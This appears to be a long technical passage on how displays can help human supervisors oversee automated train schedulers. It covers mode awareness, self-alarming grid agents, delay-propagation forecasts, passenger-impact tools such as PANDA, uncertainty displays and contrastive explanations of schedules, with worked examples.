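Automation that is working properly can also leave people uninformed. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued that the problem with automation was inadequate feedback rather than too much automation. He compared a captain who hands control to an autopilot with one who hands it to the first officer. If an engine gradually loses power, both the autopilot and the first officer will correct for the pull to one side. The first officer would probably mention that the aircraft needed more and more correction. The autopilot keeps correcting without alerting the crew until it reaches its limit, and they must then take over an aircraft in difficulty without knowing how the problem developed.

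A scheduler can hide a growing problem in the same way. If E slips from 10:07 to 10:09 and then to 10:12, the scheduler moves L from 10:15 to 10:17 and then to 10:20. Each new plan is free of conflicts, so a display of unresolved conflicts stays empty. The supervisor may first learn of the problem when L's driver is about to exceed the permitted hours and the scheduler has nothing left to adjust. A line such as "L moved later twice since 09:51, by 5 minutes in total" serves the same purpose as the first officer's remark and doesn't require an alarm.

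Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied *mode awareness* among pilots of highly automated airliners in the 1990s. A mode is a setting that determines how the automation responds to an event, and mode awareness is the supervisor's ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next. Simpler devices change mode only when someone switches them, but Sarter and Woods pointed out that more autonomous systems can also change mode by themselves, for instance on reaching a limit. People then fail to act because they have not noticed the change.

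A scheduler may normally put its plans into effect but only recommend them if it loses its connection to the interlocking. Say the connection fails at 09:55, and at 09:58 the scheduler calculates that L should wait until 10:20 and lists this change for approval. A supervisor who believes the scheduler is still in automatic mode does not act on the list, so nobody makes the change. The interlocking will keep the trains apart, but it will not prevent the extra delay. The display should therefore announce such a change of mode, give the reason and list the decisions that now need a person's approval.

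The supervisor also needs to know the area the scheduler covers, since a conflict just outside it may belong to a colleague or to nobody. The goal matters because an earlier shift may have changed it. Knowing the next action gives the supervisor a chance to object before it happens. At 09:52, a status panel could read:

> **Status:** active. Last complete run at 09:51, using data up to 09:50.
> **Mode:** automatic. Plans take effect unless you stop them.
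> **Area:** the single-track section and both approaches. The junction to the east is under manual control.
> **Goal:** least total delay at passenger stops. The night shift raised freight priority at 06:10.
> **Last action:** at 09:51, made L wait for E.
> **Next action:** at 10:05, request E's route into the section.

### Teaching software to call for help

A scheduler can be active, in the expected mode and supplied with good data, and still be unable to handle a case. Simple checks catch some of these cases, such as missing input, constraints that no plan can satisfy, or an optimality gap (how far the plan could be from the best possible one) above the solver's limit. A scheduler trained by trial and error in a simulator, a method called reinforcement learning, usually provides no such gap, so it needs another way to indicate that a decision may be unreliable.

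*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways for software to tell operators how confident it is in its proposals. In the passive approach, it attaches a confidence level to every proposal and leaves the operator to draw conclusions. In the active approach, it warns the operator when its confidence is low, as some automated cars warn their drivers to take over. Marot and colleagues built the active approach into the 2021 Learning to Run a Power Network competition, in which programs operate a simulated grid.

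The organisers tested the agents on 24 simulated weeks, in five-minute steps. About once a day, an automated opponent disconnected a line for several hours. Any line that stayed overloaded too long disconnected itself, which could start a cascade. The week ended in failure as soon as any customers lost power. The agent could reconnect parts of the grid or change the output of power plants. It could also raise an alarm and name one of three areas as the source of the trouble.

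To count, an alarm had to come between 60 and 10 minutes before the failure. Any later, and an operator would have no time to study the situation. Any earlier, and the warning would be too vague. The ideal lead time was 35 minutes, and the published formula for an alarm in that window is:

score = 100 × (1 − |lead time − 35| / 25) × area factor

The area factor is 1 if the agent names the right area and 0.67 if it does not. If the agent raises several valid alarms, only the best one counts. An agent earns the full 100 points for a week without a failure, so it gains nothing by failing on purpose. It loses 200 points for a failure without a valid alarm. The final result was weighted 30% on alarm scores and 70% on the cost of operating the grid.

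Under these rules alone, the best strategy would be to raise an alarm at every step, since one would always come at the right time. The organisers therefore gave each agent an attention budget to represent the operator's limited attention. The budget holds at most 3 points, and each alarm uses 1. Points recover at 1.5 a day, so it takes 16 hours to recover the point used for one alarm. An unnecessary alarm carries no direct penalty, but an agent that has used up its budget cannot warn of the next failure.

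| | xd_silly (first place) | SupremaciaChina (second place) |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks without failure | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Failures with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |
| Alarm score | 51.9 | 31.2 |

The winner looked for sequences of up to four actions that would relieve an overload and raised an alarm only if it found none. The runner-up combined rules with a neural network that predicted how appropriate an alarm would be. A survey, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), calls the runner-up's strategy a bit more advanced, but the agent reacted quickly to any overload and often used up its alarm budget. In one failed week, its last alarm came 75 minutes before the collapse, too early to count, and it had too little budget left for another. The two agents had six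 other failures without a valid alarm between them. In those, the alarm came only 10 minutes before the collapse, often just after the opponent had disconnected an important line.

The agents did even worse at identifying the place. The individual scores do not quite fit the published formula, but they fit a version that squares the timing error. Under that version, an alarm raised 45 minutes ahead would earn 84 points if it named the right area and 56 if it named the wrong one, and the score in the results is 56. If the organisers applied that rule, eight of the nine valid alarms named the wrong area. An operator who received a valid alarm would have had about half an hour to prepare and would probably have started in the wrong part of the grid.

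Marot and colleagues also found that in some failures, both agents' last alarm came at about the right time only because they had used up their alarm budget. With more budget, they would probably have raised another alarm later. The paper concludes that neither agent is trustworthy enough yet. The competition shows how well agents can predict their own failures under a fixed limit on alarms, but no human operators took part, so it doesn't show whether operators would respond well to the warnings.

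### Why the scheduler's own confidence is not enough

Marot and colleagues also found that a simple alarm rule gave fewer successful warnings for an expert agent, which simulates many possible actions, than for an agent that never acts. Neither agent completed any of 24 month-long scenarios. The rule raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave successful warnings in 14 scenarios for the passive agent and 10 for the expert one. When the researchers added a simulation of what would happen if the opponent disconnected a further line, the figures rose to 21 and 13.

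The passive agent's failures are easy to predict because an overload that nobody corrects will usually get worse. The expert agent resolves many overloads, so the rule raises unnecessary alarms, and the remaining failures have more complicated causes. A better scheduler may therefore fail less often but with less warning, which is harder for a supervisor who has had less practice handling failures.

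A scheduler's confidence also comes from the same data and model as its plan. If the closure of the single-track section is missing from the data, the scheduler will quickly find a plan for E and L, prove that it is optimal and report high confidence. A display that shows a confidence figure should therefore state what the figure refers to. A supervisor can check "within 8% of the best plan for the known tracks and trains" against what he or she has just heard on the telephone.

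Some evidence has to come from outside the scheduler. Leyli-abadi and colleagues' framework for critical infrastructure includes a separate function that continuously monitors the AI's behaviour for anomalies. A simple way to do this is to compare forecasts with what then happens. If 18 of the last 20 trains reached the section within 2 minutes of the time forecast ten minutes earlier, the supervisor has some reason to believe the next forecast. If only 9 did, something has changed that the model does not include, even if the scheduler's own confidence has not fallen. This check is slower than an alarm because trains have to run first, and it will miss a closure that no train has yet reached. To catch such a closure, the scheduler needs a second source, such as the signaller's record of closed tracks, and the display should show any disagreement between that source and the scheduler's data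 before E arrives.

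## Forecasting the impact of a deviation

If the data are sound and express E will reach the single-track section at 10:07, the supervisor still has to know how the 7-minute delay will affect local train L, later trains and the passengers. Most forecasts of these effects apply one simple rule repeatedly.

### How a delay spreads

An activity starts at its planned time or when everything it needs becomes available, whichever is later:

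start = max(planned start, release of everything it needs)

L is due to enter the section at 10:08, but the section is not available to it until 10:15, so L enters 7 minutes late. If E had run early and freed the section at 10:05, L would still have entered at 10:08, because the rule never moves an activity ahead of its planned time.

Slack is the difference between the time a plan allows for an activity and the shortest time the activity can take. The plan has no slack between E and L, so L is delayed by as much as E. If L then turns round at a terminus where the timetable allows 12 minutes and 5 are enough, the 7 minutes of slack absorb the whole delay, and the return trip leaves on time. If L arrived 9 minutes late, the return trip would leave 2 minutes late.

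New trouble can arise on the way, and *Finding Robust Periodic Timetables by Integrating Delay Management* (2019) gives a formula that includes it:

delay at next event = max(delay so far + new delay on the way − slack, new delay at the event itself)

If a faulty door adds 3 minutes to L's turnaround, the return trip leaves 7 + 3 − 7 = 3 minutes late. The same arithmetic applies to airlines. In *Integrating Delay-Absorption Capability into Flight Departure Delay Prediction* (2025), the slack is an aircraft's spare time on the ground, and only delay beyond that slack reaches its next flight.

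To forecast the impact across a whole network, a program treats every arrival and departure as an event and links the events that depend on each other, such as the two ends of a run or an arrival and a connecting departure. Rückert (2023) notes in *Disruptions in Public Transport* that these links never form a loop in practice, because every run takes time. The program can therefore work through the events in order.

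### The break-even point

Suppose E reaches the section *d* minutes late. If the scheduler keeps the planned order, both trains are *d* minutes late, for a total delay of 2*d* train-minutes (one train-minute is one train delayed by one minute). If L goes first, it enters on time at 10:08 and leaves at 10:14. E can then enter at 10:16, which is 16 minutes late for any *d* up to 16.

| E's lateness, *d* | Keep the order: E + L | L first: E + L | Less total delay |
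|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 5 + 5 = 10 | 16 + 0 = 16 | Keep the order |
| 6 min | 6 + 6 = 12 | 16 + 0 = 16 | Keep the order |
| 7 min | 7 + 7 = 14 | 16 + 0 = 16 | Keep the order |
| 8 min | 8 + 8 = 16 | 16 + 0 = 16 | Equal |
| 9 min | 9 + 9 = 18 | 16 + 0 = 16 | L first |
| 16 min | 16 + 16 = 32 | 16 + 0 = 16 | L first |

At the forecast delay of 7 minutes, keeping the order saves 2 train-minutes. Above 8 minutes, letting L go first is better. When E slips to 10:09, the plan the scheduler issued at 09:51 no longer gives the least delay.

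Now suppose that 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 minutes are equally likely. Keeping the order is worse in one case of five and tied in another. It is still a reasonable choice, since it averages 14 train-minutes against 16, and when it is worse, the difference is only 2. If the display shows only "7 minutes", the supervisor cannot tell that 2 more minutes of delay would reverse the choice, or how many train-minutes a wrong choice would add.

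A forecast based on a single number can also miss a knock-on delay. Software that calculates everything from the middle value, *d* = 7, would report that L's return trip leaves on time, but over the five cases it leaves 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2 minutes late.

When trains wait for connections, a slightly longer delay to one train can cause much more secondary delay. Fretter, Krumov and colleagues (2010), in *Phase Synchronization in Railway Timetables*, simulated delays in the German long-distance timetable, using the railway's rules on how long trains wait for each other. For one train, a delay of up to 4 minutes caused no secondary delay, a delay of between 4 and 9 minutes caused 4 minutes, and a delay of more than 9 minutes caused 25. If that train were forecast to be 8 minutes late and the forecast could be off by 2, the secondary delay could be either 4 minutes or 25.

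### Three forecasts a display may show

The forecast "L will be 7 minutes late" could describe what happens if nobody intervenes, if the scheduler's plan is followed, or if a named alternative is followed. A supervisor needs to know which of these the display is showing.

The forecast without intervention is the hardest to define. *Self-Organizing Railway Traffic Management* (2026) identifies conflicts by assuming that every train runs at its planned speed. A forecast made this way shows the conflict between E and L, but it leaves L on time and gives a total delay of 7 train-minutes. That total is impossible because the signals will stop one of the trains. If the display compared it with the scheduler's 14, the plan would seem to have caused 7 train-minutes of delay that were in fact unavoidable.

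A usable forecast has to include the rule that would decide the order if nobody intervened. Suppose the local rule is first come, first served. With *d* = 7, E arrives a minute before L and goes first, so the scheduler's plan changes nothing. With *d* = 9, L arrives first. Doing nothing would then cause 16 train-minutes of delay, and keeping the planned order would cause 18. If routes followed the timetable order instead, doing nothing would cause 18. The display should therefore name the rule, for example "without intervention, first come, first served".

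The forecast for the scheduler's plan shows what to expect if the supervisor accepts it, and the forecast for a named alternative shows what to expect if the supervisor chooses that instead. The forecasts have to start from the same data and cover the same trains and period. Otherwise, a 2-minute difference between them may come from a newer position report rather than from the choice of plan.

### How far ahead?

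A 20-minute forecast made at 09:51 ends at 10:11, when L is still standing at the eastern end and has lost only 3 of its 7 minutes. It also ends before L reaches the terminus, so it can't show whether the slack there absorbs the delay. A display should distinguish "no effect after 10:11" from "not calculated after 10:11".

A longer forecast captures more consequences of a deviation, but each one is less certain. *RSTGCN* (2025) compared three models on a railway zone with 499 stations, and all three made larger errors as the horizon lengthened from 1 to 12 hours. *RIDE* (2026), a public benchmark for predicting train delays, covers each train's next 15 events, or about 40 minutes on average, a range it describes as relevant to short-term dispatching. Forecasting software can report its past error for each horizon, as *Simulation-Driven Railway Delay Prediction* (2025) does in 5-minute steps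 up to 30 minutes. A supervisor could then see how far off forecasts made 17 minutes ahead usually are.

A longer horizon does not necessarily lead to better plans. *Effects of Social Interactions in Self-Organising Railway Traffic Management* (2026) tested a system in which neighbouring trains negotiate their own plans, and found no systematic fall in total delay as the horizon grew. The local problems took longer to solve, and the local plans clashed more often when the system merged them. A central scheduler has no merging step, so this result only partly applies to it.

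### Who bears the delay: PANDA

Counting train-minutes gives a full train and an empty one the same weight. If E carries 300 passengers and L carries 40, keeping the order causes 7 × 340 = 2,380 passenger-minutes of delay, and letting L go first causes 16 × 300 = 4,800. If E carries 60 and L carries 200, the figures are 1,820 and 960, so letting L go first is better. Whichever objective the scheduler uses, the supervisor needs to see how the delay is divided between the trains, since "14 train-minutes" could mean two trains 7 minutes late or one train 14 minutes late.

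PANDA, a tool that researchers at Martin Luther University Halle-Wittenberg developed with Deutsche Bahn, forecasts how passengers would be affected if a connecting train did or did not wait for people on a late one. According to Rückert, who worked on it, PANDA uses the timetable, live reports and predictions of train times, the vehicles assigned to each trip and an estimate of every passenger's intended route. It processes about 29 million messages on a typical day.

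PANDA marks the transfers at risk of being missed. When a dispatcher selects one, the program simulates holding the connecting train, passes the delay on through the network and reroutes everyone whose journey no longer works. It then simulates the same passengers' journeys without the wait. The dispatcher sees the two results side by side, including how many people would arrive with little delay and how many would be more than an hour late. A table groups the passengers by destination and route, and a map shows each group's route in a matching colour.

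PANDA bases its recommendation on seven measures: total delay at the destination, the numbers of passengers at most 5 minutes late and at least 6, 30, 60 and 120 minutes late, and the number with no acceptable way to finish their journey. It recommends whichever option does better on more of these measures. The measures overlap, so a passenger who arrives two hours late counts in four of the lateness groups. This gives long delays extra weight, which a dispatcher could not guess from the words "majority of measures".

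Dispatchers in Leipzig tried PANDA in June 2015, in a field test planned for two weeks. They liked the summary and the details of each group's journey, but were reluctant to trust software from outside their usual systems. They also sometimes noticed that its transfer times did not match their experience. After two more years of work, two of Germany's seven dispatching centres used the tool for several months. Rückert reports the dispatchers' reactions but no measured effect on passengers' delays.

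For 73,486 simulated decisions, he did calculate the smallest change in passenger numbers that would reverse the recommendation, as a share of the passengers affected. The median was 24%, but few decisions were near it. In one large group, a change of 1% to 10% was enough to reverse the recommendation, while more than 6,000 recommendations would change only if passenger numbers fell to zero.

A small error in passenger numbers can reverse a recommendation to hold a train for one or two people. For example, suppose two passengers would each lose 60 minutes if the train left without them, and 100 passengers would each lose 1 minute if it waited. Waiting is better, because it costs 100 passenger-minutes instead of 120. If one of the two is not on the late train, the 120 falls to 60 and waiting is the worse choice. Rückert suggests checking in such cases that the passengers exist. He also proposes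 showing a recommendation only if it can withstand the likely error in the data. If the passenger numbers are 80% accurate, it should take a change of more than 20% to reverse the recommendation. Over half of the recommendations meet that condition. The test covers only errors in passenger numbers, so a recommendation that passes may still be wrong because of an incorrect transfer time or a new delay.

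Making a train wait can endanger further connections. PANDA normally treats those as broken, although their trains could wait too. In 1,319 of 20,920 cases (6.3%), having a suitable combination of trains wait was better than either simple choice. Considering such combinations reduced the number of passengers at least an hour late by about 2% but raised total delay by about 3%. A display showing only one of these measures would hide the trade-off. The calculation was also too slow for live use.

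Acting early on a forecast helps some passengers and delays others. Rückert simulated a day of real delays and compared rerouting passengers as soon as a transfer seemed lost with rerouting them 15 minutes before the connecting train left. The timing made no difference for 88.4% of the rerouted passengers. Of the rest, 896 arrived earlier with early rerouting and 411 arrived later. Some of the original connections would have held after all, and some alternative routes were also delayed.

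### Causes and chances of recovery

While PANDA shows how a decision will affect passengers, Allié Supervision, a tool from the French passenger railway SNCF Voyageurs, shows why a train's forecast delay grows or shrinks along its route. It uses the timetable and live train positions. Each time it receives a new position, it takes about a second to simulate all remaining events of the operating day. The tool applies the lateness rule above, with extra rules for the spacing of trains, their order at junctions and the time they can make up.

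The operator sees an estimated arrival time for each stop and the cause of any change in the delay. The delay may fall because the timetable contains spare running time, or rise because another train goes first at a junction. For L, such a display could read "+7 at the section, waiting for E; can recover 7 minutes at the terminus". Operators can also enter an expected delay or a new order at a junction and compare the results.

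The developers tested the forecasts on a week of past traffic. They picked about 400 occasions on which a train had lost more than 5 minutes, entered each loss into the simulator and compared about 1,000 simulated arrivals with the actual ones. The simulator's average error was 5.4 minutes, compared with 7.7 for assuming that a train's delay will stay the same. The simulator was within 5 minutes in 71.3% of cases, and the simple assumption in 57.3%. Because the simulator was given each initial loss, the test measured how well it forecasts the consequences of a known delay, not whether it can foresee one. An average error of 5 minutes would be far too large for the choice between E and L, though a forecast 17 minutes ahead should be more accurate than one for a train's later stops.

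Operators at the control centre for south-eastern France then used the tool for six weeks. They said it helped them anticipate delays and conflicts, but they used the function for entering their own scenarios less. In one case, a train running 20 minutes late was due to be coupled to a punctual one. Operators would usually have cancelled the coupling, but the tool predicted that the late train would recover 10 minutes before the coupling, so they kept it, and both trains arrived on time. A forecast of recovery can therefore change a decision, but the trial was too short to measure whether operators performed better overall. No one reported checking whether the causes shown on the screen were correct.

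### Showing a range, a probability or scenarios

Allié Supervision calculates one future at a time, so it cannot show how uncertain its arrival times are. A display for E could express that uncertainty in three ways:

- **Range:** E will enter between 10:05 and 10:09.
- **Probability:** there is a 20% chance that letting L go first would cause less delay.
- **Scenarios:** the totals for each order if E is 5, 7 or 9 minutes late.

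A range is quick to read, but it needs a label showing how often the true value falls inside it. It should also extend further on the late side when the evidence is skewed that way. *A Bayesian Framework for Post-disruption Travel Time Prediction in Metro Networks* (2026) found that a model allowing for lopsided errors performed most reliably for longer journeys and extreme delays. E has a similar asymmetry. Rückert reports a common assumption that trains can make up 7% of their running time, which is only about 1 minute on E's 17-minute run, while a fault could delay it by far more, so "10:07, plus or minus 2" would be misleading. The range also shows the break-even point only if the display marks 10:08 on it.

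A probability can refer directly to the decision, but it leaves out how much is at stake. Suppose 9 minutes were as likely as the other four values together. Letting L go first would then be better half the time, yet keeping the order would still have the lower average, at 15.5 train-minutes against 16. Probabilities also need good data. Rückert compared three ways of predicting broken transfers, and the one based on past delay distributions was slightly less accurate than a simple calculation of the earliest possible arrival, perhaps because the distributions were not specific to each route. False warnings were more common after 22:00, when the railway keeps connections more readily, so predicting a broken transfer partly meant predicting what dispatchers would do.

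Scenarios show the consequences most clearly, but a supervisor may treat them as equally likely when they are not. *Graph learning-assisted logic-based Benders decomposition for distributionally robust in-station train rescheduling* (2026) notes that both the probabilities and the values of scenarios affect how a schedule is judged. A quantile dot plot can combine the two. *Evaluating judgment of spatial correlation in visual displays of scalar field distributions* (2025) describes this kind of plot as showing evenly spaced quantiles as separate units. For E, the plot could have five dots on a time axis, with one to the right of 10:08. Counting dots is easy, but *Behavioral Study of Dashboard Mechanisms* (2025) cites an argument that people who read such a display correctly do not necessarily make the best decision.

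### A test with nurse schedulers

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, October 2026) tested ranges with 16 staff at a hospital: 12 ward managers or assistant managers, who plan shifts, and four registered nurses. The prototype forecast the demand for care and unplanned absences over the next 30 days, and marked days that needed more or fewer staff.

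Each participant used three versions. The first showed the forecast as a line, and the second added a shaded band for the range of likely values, with a note on how to read it. The third also showed how accurate the previous month's forecasts had been. The researchers drew the 95% bands by hand to suit the tasks, so the study tested how people read the bands, not whether the bands were accurate.

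Participants easily found the days that needed action, scoring at least 0.94 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed days and wrongly named ones. When asked which days had the least certain absence forecast, they scored 0.31 with the band and 0.50 with the band and the history. For the most certain demand forecast, the scores were 0.38 and 0.28 respectively. Many looked for the peak or trough of the band instead of its width, even after reading the note. They found more of the days with the least certain absences when the history was shown, but that version always came last, so practice may explain the improvement.

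The band also lowered participants' confidence in their decisions, from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale. Rollwagen and colleagues treat this as a drawback, but less confidence may be appropriate when a forecast is uncertain. Confidence was not significantly related to how well participants answered, so the drop does not show that they decided better or worse. A more practical problem, raised in participants' comments, was that several did not know what to do with the information. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another suggested planning extra staff on days when the absence forecast was uncertain.

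A second part of the study tested short explanations of six suggested shift changes. Most participants welcomed the explanations, but accepted about as many suggestions with them (4.50 on average) as without (4.44). Eye tracking showed that, with explanations, participants spent a larger share of their time looking at the suggestions and a smaller share looking at the shift plan. Rollwagen and colleagues infer that the explanations partly replaced checking, which is plausible, but eye tracking does not measure how carefully people check.

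The study involved first-time users at one hospital, and its tasks differ from a dispatcher's. A shift planner works weeks ahead and compares many days on one chart, while the supervisor of E and L has minutes and needs one arrival time. The supervisor would therefore have less time to open an explanatory note. But dispatchers see how a forecast turned out within minutes, many times a shift, so they might learn to read a range that confused the planners. They are also less likely to misread a band's height as its width when the time axis shows only one interval.

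The difficulty of turning uncertainty into action probably does carry over. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend attaching guidance to the uncertainty itself, along with worked examples and plain warnings when it passes a threshold. For the single-track section, the display could read:

> E is expected at 10:07, probably between 10:05 and 10:09. Keeping the order causes less total delay if E arrives before 10:08. If E arrives later, letting L go first causes less.

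## Explaining why the scheduler chose a plan

At 09:51 the scheduler made local train L wait for express E. A supervisor who knows what the wait will cost may still doubt that it was the right decision, and can ask three things about it:

- Why does E go first?
- Why does L not go first?
- What would have to change for L to go first?

Khan (2026), in *Why Not?*, a paper on scheduling satellites, sorts operators' questions in the same way, into "why", "why not" and "what if".

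"Why" is the vaguest of these because it leaves out the alternative. "Why is L waiting at the eastern end?" could mean "instead of going first" or "instead of waiting at the last station, where passengers could get off", and these have very different answers. A *contrastive explanation* compares the chosen decision with a named alternative. Mussi and colleagues note in their 2024 position paper that people usually explain things to each other this way. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change in the input that would have led to a different decision, but many authors use the two terms interchangeably.

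"Because E has priority" is a poor answer to "why not L first?" because the supervisor cannot tell from it whether putting L first is impossible or would only cause more delay. The supervisor can order L first if the only drawback is delay, but if it is impossible, something else has to change before L can go first.

### When the alternative is impossible

Suppose the supervisor asks why L cannot enter the single-track section at its timetabled time of 10:08. Three requirements conflict: E enters at 10:07, L enters at 10:08, and only one train may use the section at a time. These form a *minimal conflicting set*, meaning that they cannot all be met, but dropping any one makes it possible to meet the rest.

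A scheduling model can contain thousands of requirements, and a program has to find the few that conflict. The simplest method is deletion. The program leaves out one requirement at a time and checks whether any plan satisfies the rest. If no plan does, the program discards that requirement for good. If one does, the requirement is part of the conflict and the program puts it back. Suppose the list for E and L also includes E's platform at the next station and the time by which L must reach its terminus.

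| Requirement left out | Does any plan satisfy the rest? | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| E uses platform 2 at the next station | No | Discards it |
| L reaches the terminus by 10:30 | No | Discards it |
| E enters at 10:07 | Yes, E can enter at 10:16 | Puts it back |
| L enters at 10:08 | Yes, L can enter at 10:15 | Puts it back |
| One train at a time | Yes, but only on paper | Puts it back |

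After five checks, the three remaining requirements are the minimal conflicting set. A list of *n* requirements takes *n* checks, and each check only has to determine whether any plan exists, not find the best one.

The set does not show which requirement to give up. The signals enforce one train at a time, so the supervisor can choose only between holding L until 10:15 and holding E until 10:16. A program could mark requirements that nobody in the control room can change, but a person would first have to identify them.

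The set may also leave out an obstacle. Say a signaller has locked the points at the eastern end until 10:12. L's entry at 10:08 then conflicts with both the lock and E, which makes two minimal conflicting sets, and the deletion method finds only one. If it tests the lock first, it discards it, because E still blocks L. The supervisor reads that E is in the way, holds E, and finds that L still cannot move. The program can guard against this by re-solving the problem with the proposed change before it shows the answer.

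### Certificates for satellite schedules

Khan applies the method to satellites that photograph places on request. Each order needs a pass over the target, enough free storage for the image, and a later pass over a ground station to transmit it. The scheduler chooses the orders with the greatest total value. It answers a question with a *certificate*, a small set of constraints and values that anyone can check against the scheduler's model.

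When an operator asks why an order is missing, the program adds the requirement that the schedule include it and solves the problem again. If no such schedule exists, the program finds a minimal set of conflicting constraints by deleting those that the conflict doesn't depend on. Every constraint has a label such as "storage", "downlink" or "deadline", so the operator reads words instead of equation numbers. If a schedule does exist, the program lists the orders it would displace and the value that would be lost, then checks whether each of those orders must be displaced. For a scheduled order, the program shows which limits the order reaches and how much value the schedule would lose if another order replaced it.

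To test the certificates, Khan built one scenario with three radar satellites, ten orders and a single ground station on Svalbard. Two of the satellites have orbits that never come within reach of the station. The third can reach it, but has 1.6 GB of free storage, and each image needs 1.8 GB. The scheduler accepted one order. It rejected two that were possible but worth less than what they would displace, and seven that were impossible.

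The certificates for those seven orders cited 15 constraints, two or three in most cases. The tests covered four properties:

- *Soundness:* the cited constraints had to be enough to rule the order out, and each had to be necessary. All 15 passed.
- *Minimality:* no smaller part of a set could be enough by itself. All seven sets met this condition.
- *Counterfactual validity:* changes based on the cited constraints, such as more storage or an added downlink, had to make the order possible. This worked for all seven.
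- *Stability:* running the solver with eight different random seeds had to give the same explanations. All 28 pairs of runs matched exactly.

As Khan points out, soundness and stability follow from the algorithm, so these perfect scores mainly confirm that the program implements it correctly. The tests don't cover the choice between two minimal conflicting sets, which depends on the order in which the program tries the constraints.

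Khan compared the certificates with explanations from a separate program that could read the schedule but not query the solver. For each rejected order, this program checked each possible imaging pass and reported what blocked the most promising one. For two of the seven orders, it reported a missing downlink, although storage would have blocked the order anyway. An operator might have paid for an extra ground-station contact and gained nothing. For three others, it reported the missing downlink but not the full storage on the third satellite, although both were necessary to rule the order out.

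Khan considers the incomplete answers the more serious problem, because they can lead to corrections that have no effect. In these three cases, though, removing either obstacle would have made the order possible. An operator who knew only about the downlink would still have had a correction that worked, but might have missed a better one. The unnecessary downlink in the other two cases seems worse. The comparison also favors the certificates, since Khan used them as the correct answers.

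Finding all seven certificates took 0.44 seconds. In larger synthetic problems, the time for one certificate rose from 0.18 seconds with 25 orders to 11.3 seconds with 200. A supervisor with a single question could probably wait that long, but explaining every rejected order in the largest problem took 14 minutes. A display for busy controllers should therefore calculate explanations on request, or start with the decisions that are due soonest. Khan tested correctness on only one small scenario and has not yet tested the explanations with mission operators.

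### When the alternative is possible but worse

If E may wait, L can enter at 10:08 and E at 10:16 without violating any constraint. The scheduler rejected this plan because of its *objective*, the quantity it tries to minimize or maximize. The answer to "why not L first?" is that the total delay would be 16 train-minutes instead of 14.

The answer can reverse when the objective changes, as it did with the earlier passenger counts. Now suppose E carries 100 passengers and L carries 300.

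| Objective | Keep the order | L first | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train-minutes | 7 + 7 = 14 | 16 + 0 = 16 | Keep the order |
| Passenger-minutes | 7 × 100 + 7 × 300 = 2,800 | 16 × 100 + 0 × 300 = 1,600 | L first |

Making L wait saves 2 train-minutes and costs passengers 1,200 minutes. A message reading "E goes first because this minimises delay" would be true of the scheduler's calculation, yet it could persuade the supervisor to accept a plan that is much worse for the people on the trains. The display therefore has to state the objective in words, along with what it ignores:

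> If L went first, E would be 16 minutes late and L would be on time, for a total delay of 16 train-minutes instead of 14. The scheduler counts all trains equally and does not use passenger numbers.

A supervisor who knows that L is full of commuters can decide whether it should go first without an exact count. With 100 passengers on E, letting L go first is better if L carries at least 129.

Objectives with several terms are harder to present. Khan's satellite scheduler adds up the value of the orders, weighted by priority, and subtracts penalties for cloud, delivery delays and ground station use. An operator who reads that a plan is "worse by 12 points" cannot tell whether the difference is a lost image or a slightly cloudier one. It helps to show each term separately, with its assigned weight.

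The comparison may also show that the alternative is better. ADA-PMB's 10% limit, for example, leaves room for a better plan. Suppose a scheduler's plan has an objective value of 100, where lower is better, and solving again with L first gives 97. The correct explanation is that the scheduler stopped before finding the better plan, so the display should not attribute the choice to a constraint or priority.

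### Arguments for and against an assignment

Another way to explain a schedule is *abstract argumentation*, which treats every possible decision as an argument that can attack others. In its simplest form, "worker 1 does job A" and "worker 2 does job A" attack each other, because only one worker should do the job. A set of arguments is *stable* if its members don't attack each other and together attack every argument outside the set. In this simple form, a stable set gives each job to exactly one worker.

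*Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation* (Leigh, Letsios and colleagues, 2025) uses such networks to plan field work for utilities. Separate networks cover whether each job has exactly one worker, whether workers have the right skills, the order of each worker's jobs, and the total time each worker spends on jobs and travel. The program tries to keep the longest of these totals as short as possible. If a worker lacks a skill for a job, the argument for that assignment attacks itself. If moving a job to someone else would shorten the longest total, the program removes the existing assignment's attack on the better one, so the schedule is no longer stable. The explanation comes from the broken condition, such as a missing skill or a move that would save time.

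In one task from the user study, worker 1 had job B, and worker 2 had jobs C, D and A, in that order. If only distance counts and both workers start and finish at the origin of the map, worker 2 travels 22.2 units and worker 1 travels 14.1. Moving C to worker 1 cuts worker 2's distance to 12.9 and raises worker 1's to 19.5. The longest journey falls from 22.2 to 19.5, so the argument for the old assignment fails, and the tool can show which move improves on it.

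For E and L, "E first" and "L first" would attack each other. "E first" withstands the attack when the scheduler counts train-minutes, but not when it counts passenger-minutes. The network makes the disagreement easy to see, but the objective still determines which option prevails.

In the study, 28 employees of Terranova, a company that supplies software to utilities, corrected poor or impossible schedules. They did half the questions by hand and half with the tool, and the researchers varied which questions came with the tool and in what order. Accuracy was 74% with the tool and 54% by hand. The median time per question was 71 seconds with the tool and 368 by hand.

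The differences are large, but it's unclear how much the explanations contributed. The tool also suggested changes, calculated costs and drew charts, and nobody used a version with those functions but no explanations. The researchers also counted a schedule as correct if it passed the tool's own checks, which gave an advantage to people who had access to those checks.

The tool did not help with every question. When participants had to choose the best of several finished schedules, they did better by hand, possibly because downloading and comparing the schedules in the tool was confusing. In another question, a job needed two instruments that belonged to different workers. The tool kept suggesting that participants move the job, but the solution was to move an instrument. Only 29% of those who answered that question got it right.

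The tool also recommended a schedule when a better one existed, which some people found by hand. This can happen because the tool tests only single moves and swaps of two jobs. Every optimal schedule passes those tests, but a schedule that passes may still be improved by moving three jobs at once. It would be accurate to label such a result "No better swap found" rather than "optimal".

### Crosscheck and the rover's schedule

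Some schedulers never compare the plan with the alternative the supervisor has in mind. The scheduler for Perseverance, NASA's Mars 2020 rover, takes activities in order of priority and puts each one in the plan if it fits. It never moves an activity it has already placed. Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020) explain in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* that a version of the program has to run on the rover's slow computer, where going back over earlier choices would take too long.

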